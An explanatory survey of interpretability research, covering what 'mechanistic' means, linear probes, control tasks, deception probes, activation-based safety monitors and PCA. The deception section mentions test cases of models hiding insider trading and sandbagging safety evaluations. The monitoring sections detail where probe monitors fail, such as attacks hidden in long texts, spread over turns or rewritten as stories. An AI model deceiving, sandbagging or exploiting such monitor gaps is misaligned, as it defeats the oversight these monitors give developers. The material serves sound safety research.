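*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised. For example, an explanation of how the heart pumps blood describes its chambers and valves, what each does, and the order in which they act.

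Explaining something by a mechanism differs from explaining it by a law, which states a regularity that holds across many cases, as in much of physics, and need not mention any parts. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the view that mechanisms suit biology and neuroscience better, since those fields have few universal laws. The rule that a language model continues a repeated pattern would be a small law. It may predict the output well, but it doesn't describe the induction circuit that produces it. The boundary between laws and mechanisms is open to dispute, though, and *From Observation to Insight* itself treats laws as mechanisms of exceptionally broad scope.

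Saphra and Wiegreffe derive the name from causal mechanisms, the functions in a causal model that turn some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). The idea fits neural networks well because researchers can set an activation to any value and see what changes, which they can rarely do with a brain. It is less clear whether Olah had this philosophical idea in mind. In his two posts, he mentions saliency maps, weights and algorithms, but not philosophy. Before his term caught on, language researchers had also occasionally used "mechanisms" for a model's internal algorithm, following the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the question of what a system computes from how it computes it.

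People usually explain an outcome by its closest cause, because a full causal history would be too long to be useful. Some researchers, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi, want a mechanistic explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that even the explanation of induction heads doesn't meet this standard, because it would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pair and how it gets from attending to B to predicting it. Defining "mechanistic" this way would exclude most of the early work that made the term popular, and few researchers have adopted the definition.

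### Four uses of the word

Researchers may mean different things by "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish narrow and broad technical uses, which depend on what the work does, from narrow and broad cultural uses, which depend on who did the work or which field it belongs to.

A researcher could run three projects on the French example from earlier. In the first, she trains a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether a text is in French. In the second, she adds a steering vector that makes the model write French. In the third, she traces the circuit the model uses to recognise French and checks each step by patching activations.

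| "Mechanistic" means that the work... | Linear probe | Steering vector | Circuit study |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds causal mechanisms inside the network (narrow technical) | No | Disputed | Yes |
| describes the network's internals in any way (broad technical) | Yes | Yes, if she uses it to study the activations | Yes |
| comes from the mechanistic interpretability community (narrow cultural) | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher | Depends on the researcher |
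| belongs to interpretability research (broad cultural) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The steering vector is hard to classify. Barez and colleagues say a mechanistic analysis must work with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening, and they count steering as an intervention. The French vector meets both conditions, since adding it changes the output. But Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow definition requires a mechanism that explains how the network gets from input to output, and the vector alone does not provide one.

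Technical definitions of mechanistic interpretability disagree about whether it includes probes. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the study of the mechanisms that let a network generalise. They distinguish it from building models that are simple enough to read and from explaining a model's individual decisions. Their central question is how a model solves a whole class of problems, so they include probes that find directions carrying the same information across many examples. Barez and colleagues exclude probes that only predict. The difference matters less than it seems, because Sharkey and colleagues also list the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causes as an open problem.

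The narrow cultural use leads to the strangest classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and "research taste". He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique. In that paper, Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to locate and edit facts in a language model. Other researchers had applied it to neural networks two years before that paper. Jacob Andreas, who works on language models, suggested in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly "the authors' social network".

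### Two communities and one subject

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside language models since at least 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the main ACL conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. They trained probes, studied attention patterns and looked for neurons that responded to sentiment or grammar, and they argued at length about what each method could prove. For example, some early probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model's vectors, a problem much like the one Adebayo and colleagues found with saliency maps.

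Olah and several colleagues brought his approach to this field in 2021, after they had moved to Anthropic and turned from images to language. Studying circuits had been a departure from earlier work in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the goals and methods of the language work continued what others were already doing. The two groups hardly knew each other.

Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because of arguments that language models might threaten humanity's existence, and because they hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI alignment community opposed publishing at all, because the findings might help others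 build more dangerous systems. The older group published in peer-reviewed venues and was more interested in linguistics.

In 2023 the older group began to complain in public. Andreas wrote sarcastically that he was excited it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models through their internal representations, but complained that it left out about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Shauli Ravfogel similarly objected that many of the claims in a post using sparse autoencoders had appeared before. Only the autoencoder was new, he wrote, and he strongly suspected that many of the findings didn't need it. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability may have contributed, since their reading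 lists often began in 2021 or 2022.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Research on induction heads supports this reply. Earlier studies had described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, whereas Olsson and colleagues explained how heads in different layers work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have both published in NLP venues, accept that this went further than earlier work. They add that mechanistic interpretability researchers more often supported their interpretations of attention patterns with causal tests, and that some NLP researchers now study circuits too. The charge of reinvention is therefore fair for much of the work on probes and directions, but weaker for the work on circuits.

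Both sides contributed to the separation. Mechanistic interpretability researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were silent on their forums because they weren't interested, but many NLP researchers did not know the forums existed. ACL's restrictions on posting papers before review, since lifted, also discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting there. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit, and BlackboxNLP put some of them on a panel in 2023. In slides for a November 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that these researchers still rarely came.

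### How researchers use the term now

The name did spread. Mechanistic interpretability attracted students and millions of dollars in grants from charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this gave NLP researchers good reason to adopt the label, whatever methods they used. By 2024 Olah himself was calling mechanistic interpretability "an umbrella term for a variety of other things".

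The field's workshops have come to describe it more broadly. In 2024, the organisers of the first one at ICML described the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand. The call for papers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any work that helps to "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". For the 2026 edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the subject as "the study of how neural networks function".

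BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, still uses the term in a narrower sense. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) links mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering and lists it as one topic among several, alongside saliency methods and probing. A probing paper could therefore count as mechanistic interpretability at the other workshop but as a separate topic at BlackboxNLP.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka doubt that academics have widely adopted the term. In the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, they found 23 works from 2024 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They acknowledge that such searches miss blogs and forums, as well as papers that study the same things under other names. The low count therefore reflects where the field publishes and what researchers call their work more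 than how much of it exists.

In 2026, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, returned to a definition close to the narrow technical one, but they applied it to how a researcher uses a method rather than to the method itself. Using a probe only to predict whether a text is French falls outside their definition. If the researcher then changes the activations along the probe's direction and tests whether the model's output changes, the probe becomes part of a mechanistic analysis.

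## What can a linear probe show?

To build a linear probe that detects French, a researcher runs a model on a few hundred texts, half in French and half in English. From each run she saves one activation, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 15, and labels it 1 for French or 0 for English. She then fits the formula

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

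Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is French. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over the French texts and $-\log(1-p)$ over the English ones. Fitting the probe does not change the language model's weights.

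Suppose the fit gives $w = (1, -2, 1)$ and $b = -3$. For the activation $(4, 1, 6)$, the score is $4 - 2 + 6 - 3 = 5$, so $p = 0.993$. For $(1, 2, 3)$, the score is $-3$ and $p = 0.047$. Only the activation's projection onto $w$ affects the result.

She has to test the probe on texts she didn't use to fit it. An activation may contain 4,096 numbers, so with only a few dozen training texts, some choice of $w$ will almost always separate them perfectly, even if she labels them at random. Testing on new texts rules out that kind of success, but the probe may still rely on a difference she didn't intend, because any two topics differ in many ways. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which probes for politically sensitive topics with 48 prompts, therefore also trains "null probes" on harmless contrasts such as food against technology. If these are just as accurate, the political probe's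 accuracy is no evidence that the model represents political sensitivity in particular.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which she counts a text as French. To avoid choosing one, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*). If three French texts score 9, 6 and 2 and three English texts score 5, 1 and 0, the French text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

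### Why probes are linear

The name comes from Alain and Bengio (2016). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio trained a separate probe at each of many layers of the image classifier ResNet-50 to predict the image's label. The probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time, and the probe after the last block was wrong 31% of the time. Probes at deeper layers had more numbers to work with, which may explain some of the improvement, but the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks with outputs of equal size.

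A layer cannot contain more information about an image than the pixels did, but the network puts the information in a form that is easier to use from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from them.

A probe can measure what a network has achieved by a given layer only if the probe is too simple to do the work itself. A powerful enough classifier could find a lion in the raw pixels, as ResNet-50 does, so its success at some layer would be little evidence of what the network had achieved by then. A linear probe can only weight its inputs and add them up, which is also how a neuron begins its computation. It can therefore miss a property that the network stores in a curved or otherwise nonlinear arrangement.

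Even a linear probe can do well on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small classifier of handwritten digits before training it, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers with random weights. A probe result therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the result for the same network before training.

Language researchers took up the method at about the same time. By 2019 they had trained probes to predict parts of speech, word forms, sentence structure and aspects of meaning from the activations of language models and translation systems. Many used small neural networks as probes because they thought useful properties might not be linear.

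### Has the probe learned the task itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether high accuracy in these studies came from the activations or from the probes. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". For comparison, they created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, which it kept in every sentence. "Ran" might always be tag 12 and "dog" always tag 31. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

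Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, and it could memorise an arbitrary list almost as well as it could learn those tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's accuracy seems to be stronger evidence, although that probe also memorised a good deal.

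Considering selectivity can also change which layer appears to encode grammar best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Their higher accuracy on the first layer may be because they can identify individual words more easily there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the model for the tags instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. An activation that identifies the word already contains the information needed to look up a random tag, so it is hard to say how much of the result comes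 from the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for the specific shortcut that concerns them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising an activation's position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which leaves only the position to learn from. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

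### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A selective probe can still detect information that plays no part in the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse at its job. If $d$ is the direction of a probe, they replace each activation with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d,$$

which leaves only the part perpendicular to $d$. One removal is seldom enough, because another direction may carry the same information. They therefore train a new probe on the reduced activations, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label.

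They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, the input included the words BERT had to predict, and it got 94% of them right before any directions were deleted.

| Property removed | Accuracy of the original probe | Directions removed | Words right afterwards | Words right after random removal |
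|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did not worsen BERT's word predictions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT was trained, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers and not erased them. Parts of speech, by contrast, clearly matter to its predictions.

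The drop to 7.1% for grammatical relations is less convincing than it looks. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing the same number at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the missing labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This restored accuracy for parts of speech, but accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other information too.

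Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model depended on the property. Six cases are too few to establish how the two are related in general, but the phrase boundary result shows that a probe can accurately detect a property that makes no difference to the model's output.

### Probes for deception

Researchers now also train probes to detect when a model is being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known attempt in 2025, using the model Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

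1. Take a true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
2. Present it as the model's own answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. Leave out the last five tokens. The sentence then stops before it is clear whether it will be true or false.
4. Train a linear probe on the activations at the remaining tokens to predict which instruction came before.

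The words at those tokens are identical in both versions, so the activations can differ only because of the instruction. Bajwa and Poesio used the same design with 306 facts. They also did not apply the probe to the instruction itself, where the word "honest" or "deceptive" would have revealed the answer.

The probe did surprisingly well on situations quite unlike its training data. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. But it sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and follow-up work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

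When Natarajan and colleagues used the recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the average AUROC over ten sets of deceptive and honest answers was only 0.689. Results for individual sets ranged from 0.984, where a prompt had told the model to lie, to 0.374, where the model was under pressure to contradict something it knew. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually gave the honest answers higher scores. Probes trained directly on each set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers within each set, but mostly along a different direction from the one the instructions had produced.

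In one of the mistakes, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The model had been prompted to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues think the probe may respond to situations in which the role calls for a lie, whether or not the model tells one.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes. The evidence that matching probes to kinds of deception helps is mixed. Picking the best specialised probe for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this relied on knowing the test results. On artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception,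 the probe meant for each kind was among the best three for eight of them.

### From a ranking to an alarm

A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, because an alarm needs a threshold that produces very few false positives. Suppose one in 10,000 requests is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it will catch 90 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms.

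Developers therefore care about how much a probe detects at a very low false positive rate, which AUROC barely reflects. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold fixed in advance. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave nearly 20% on the test data.

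Long tasks make this harder, since every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps and the errors are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless 50-step tasks ($1 - 0.99^{50}$).

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have nevertheless put probes to work, mainly because they are cheap. The model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model that reads every conversation can double the cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the ones that Google now runs on Gemini. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. The error rates depended heavily on the kind of text:

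| Error | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Probe selected by Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary harmless requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks inside very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
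| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe misses harmful requests in long texts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score $-1$ each, the average is almost exactly $-1$. Taking the highest running average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of long harmless texts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, which makes it nonlinear, and then takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens.

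Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini classified the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to stop people extracting information about weapons from Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so at most 0.05% were false alarms, while the previous generation had refused 0.38%. The new system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a language model that checks every exchange.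 Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that running it adds about 1% to the computation.

The newest monitors give up more of the probe's simplicity for accuracy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, the network caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. Running on one additional processor, it slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6%. However, its success is weaker evidence of how the model arranges the information than a linear probe's success would be.

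### When the texts change

The training data for such monitors is almost always synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), so in real use they are applied to texts unlike those they were trained on. A probe may then fail because it learned something that merely accompanied the property in training. For example, probes for "evaluation awareness" are supposed to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. If all the tests are formatted exam questions and all the other prompts are casual messages, a probe can reach nearly 100% from the format alone. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore matches the lengths of test and non-test prompts, removes giveaways such as "Answer:" fields, and trains on tests and non-tests in both formats.

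Length, style and topic all change together in ordinary comparisons between datasets. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated some of these changes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained probes on four models to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions in textbook style, and the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.775. Rewriting the same material as a patient's question, a clinical note or casual internet prose lowered the AUROC by about 0.10, while changing the medical specialty lowered it by only 0.03. Moving to other exam collections reduced it by 0.12 for one and 0.21 for another, where the probes were barely better than chance.

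Mishra and colleagues then rewrote questions from the second collection in the format of the original ones, but the AUROC did not improve. By elimination, they suspect that the problem lies in how the second collection's wrong answers were written. The probes may have learned partly what a wrong answer looks like in one exam. They also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation. The value of $p$ was unreliable too, since the confidence it implied differed from the probes' actual accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

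*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that a probe trained on some tasks mostly fails to separate correct from incorrect answers on other tasks, especially when the answers are long. New probes trained on those other tasks still work well, so the information is present but lies in a different direction. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar drop for probes that grade the proficiency of language learners. Their agreement with human graders fell from 0.587 to 0.379 (1 would be perfect) on new collections of essays, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of the essays.

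A probe can also transfer well and still detect something different from what its name suggests. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones, using posts from Twitter and from Reddit. Probes trained on one site worked fairly well on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7–0.8. But when they ranked the same posts with a probe from each site, the top fifths of the two rankings often had an overlap below 0.2 (the number of posts on both lists divided by the number on either), which means they shared less than a third of their posts.

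Two probes can have the same AUROC and still rank different examples highest, because AUROC does not depend on the order among the positive examples. Suppose that questions A, B, C and D are rhetorical and four others are not. One probe ranks A and B highest, then C and D, and another ranks C and D highest, then A and B. If both rank the four non-rhetorical questions last, both have an AUROC of 1, although neither of the first probe's top two questions is in the second probe's top two.

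The highest-scoring posts on the Reddit direction were long arguments built around rhetorical questions, while those on the Twitter direction were short outbursts such as "Wait, what?" In one comparison, the top 1% of posts averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. The post that ranked third on the Reddit direction ranked 240th on the Twitter direction. Both probes detect rhetorical questions, but they do not share a single "rhetorical question direction".

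### Which question a probe answers

A probe answers only one of the three questions about an activation: what information it contains. The answer applies only to texts like those in the test. A control task makes that answer more trustworthy but no broader. Elazar and colleagues had to change BERT's activations to learn whether it used the information, and even their experiment does not show how BERT identifies a word's part of speech.

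A linear probe may be enough for monitoring. If harmful requests reliably differ from harmless ones along some direction in the model's activations, a probe can detect them whether or not the model uses that direction. But a developer who does not know why the requests differ cannot predict which new ones the probe will miss, and has to keep testing it on new examples.

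## What does principal component analysis find in activations?

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to look for properties they have already thought of. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels, but researchers then have to work out what, if anything, each direction it finds means.

### How PCA works

PCA takes three steps:

1. Compute the average activation $\mu$ and subtract it from each of the $n$ activations $h_i$. This is called centring.
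2. Form the covariance matrix,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each number in the activation. Every other entry measures how much two of the numbers vary together.

3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$. These are the directions $v$ that the matrix stretches without turning, so that $Cv = \lambda v$. The stretching factor $\lambda$ equals the variance of the activations along $v$.

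The eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$ is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and a researcher collects them from four texts. Their average is $(5, 5)$.

| Text | Activation | After centring | Along first component | Along second component |
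|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, French | (9, 7) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Long, English | (7, 9) | (2, 4) | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| Short, French | (3, 1) | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| Short, English | (1, 3) | (−4, −2) | −4.24 | −1.41 |

The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 \\ 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad v_2 = (0.71,\ -0.71),$$

with variances of 18 and 2. The first component accounts for 90% of the total variance and separates long texts from short ones. The second separates French from English. PCA never saw the names in the left-hand column. If the researcher wanted a direction for French and kept only the first component, she would have discarded the one she needed.

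The sign of a component is arbitrary. The activations vary as much along $(-0.71, -0.71)$ as along $v_1$, so a long text may score high in one analysis and low in the next. *Acoustic-Emergent Phonology in the Amplitude Envelope of Child-Directed Speech*, which applies PCA to speech, drops the signs before averaging components from different samples, because components with opposite signs would cancel.

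### Grammar in a recurrent network

Researchers were already using PCA to study language networks around 1990. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences with a 23-item vocabulary. At each word, the network computed a hidden state of 70 numbers from that word and the previous hidden state. Elman gave each word an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked "boy" as a noun or as singular.

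Some sentences had relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" and not "feeds", the network has to keep track of the plural "boys" while it processes "who Mary chases". It learned to do this, and its predictions came close to the true next-word probabilities.

Elman ran the training sentences through the finished network, saved the hidden states and computed their principal components. He then followed the hidden state along these components, word by word, as the network read test sentences:

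- The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart until the main verb and then met, at the point where the network no longer needed the information.
- The first and third components together separated verbs that require an object ("chases"), verbs that allow one ("sees") and verbs that take none ("walks").
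- The first and eleventh components together showed how clauses were nested. Each relative clause traced roughly the same path as the main clause, but in a shifted position. This pattern broke down after about three levels of nesting.

A researcher who plotted only the first two or three components would have missed the nesting. Elman found it by searching many components for ones that matched the grammar, so he needed to know roughly what he was looking for, even though computing the components didn't require that knowledge. He also didn't change any hidden states, so his plots don't prove that the network used the information about nesting.

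### A gender direction from ten pairs of words

PCA finds whatever varies in the data, so a researcher can influence what it finds by choosing the data. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did this with 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. They chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son".

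In their algorithm, they centred each pair on its own midpoint. For "she" and "he", this leaves

$$\tfrac12(\text{she}-\text{he}) \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12(\text{she}-\text{he}),$$

which removes everything the two words have in common. If all ten pairs differ in a similar way, the first component will be close to the direction they share. It accounted for most of the variance in the differences. Ten vectors always have some first component, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran PCA on ten random vectors, where the variance fell off much more gradually from one component to the next.

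They then removed this direction from words that should be gender-neutral, using the same subtraction that Elazar and colleagues later used on BERT. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to be equally close to every neutral word. Before these changes, 19% of the vectors' 150 best "she" and "he" analogies were gender stereotypes according to most raters, compared with 6% afterwards. The original vectors completed the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the altered ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed.

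The pairs had to be adjusted because the gender direction did not contain every bias. For example, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap was larger than for other pairs. The first component can summarise what ten pairs share but miss a bias specific to one of them.

### Editing pictures with components

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal components to control the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into a realistic picture. One of these networks, StyleGAN2, first converts the random vector into an intermediate vector $w$ of 512 numbers, which controls every layer that produces the picture.

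Härkönen and colleagues generated a million of these intermediate vectors and ran PCA on them, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. To edit a picture, they moved its vector along the components:

$$w' = w + Vx$$

The columns of $V$ are the components, and the entries of $x$ set how far to move along each. If $x$ is zero except for a 2 in the first position, the edit adds twice the first component. This is effectively activation steering with directions from PCA.

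In a model trained on portraits, the first component mostly changed the apparent gender of the face, and the second turned the head but also changed gender. Across the models tested, only about the first 20 components affected viewpoint and layout. Later ones changed colours, backgrounds and details. The first 100 components accounted for 85% of the variance in the portrait model and were enough to reproduce nearly all of a face's overall appearance.

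A comparison with random directions shows that the components captured something specific to the network. With a model trained on cats, Härkönen and colleagues kept the first eight components fixed and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed about the same while the cat's appearance changed. When they randomised the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose changed and the appearance stayed the same. Eight random directions did not separate pose from appearance in this way. Fixing them left almost everything free to change, and randomising them changed almost nothing.

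Still, many components mixed several properties. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, perhaps because advertisements show sports cars there, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Applying a component at only some of the layers could separate the effects. Applying the second portrait component to only the first three layers, for example, gave a fairly pure head turn. People had to find these combinations of components and layers by moving sliders, looking at the pictures and naming what they saw.

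### The Assistant Axis

A language model can play many characters, and after its initial training, developers train it further to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to find out how activations differ between this default assistant and other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost", and wrote five instructions for each with the help of another model. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A separate language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character or not at all. They discarded the answers that were not in character. For each role, they then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the remaining answers, keeping full and partial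 role-play separate. This gave each model between 377 and 463 role vectors. Because every role faced the same questions, most differences in subject matter should have averaged out, leaving mainly the differences between roles.

PCA on the role vectors gave a similar first component in all three models. Roles such as "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan" were at one end, and "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" were at the other. The models' default answers, which were not used in the PCA, lay almost at the evaluator end of this component but much nearer the middle of the next nine. Later components were harder to interpret and less consistent across models. For example, the order of the roles on Gemma's third component was nearly uncorrelated with their order on the other two models' third components.

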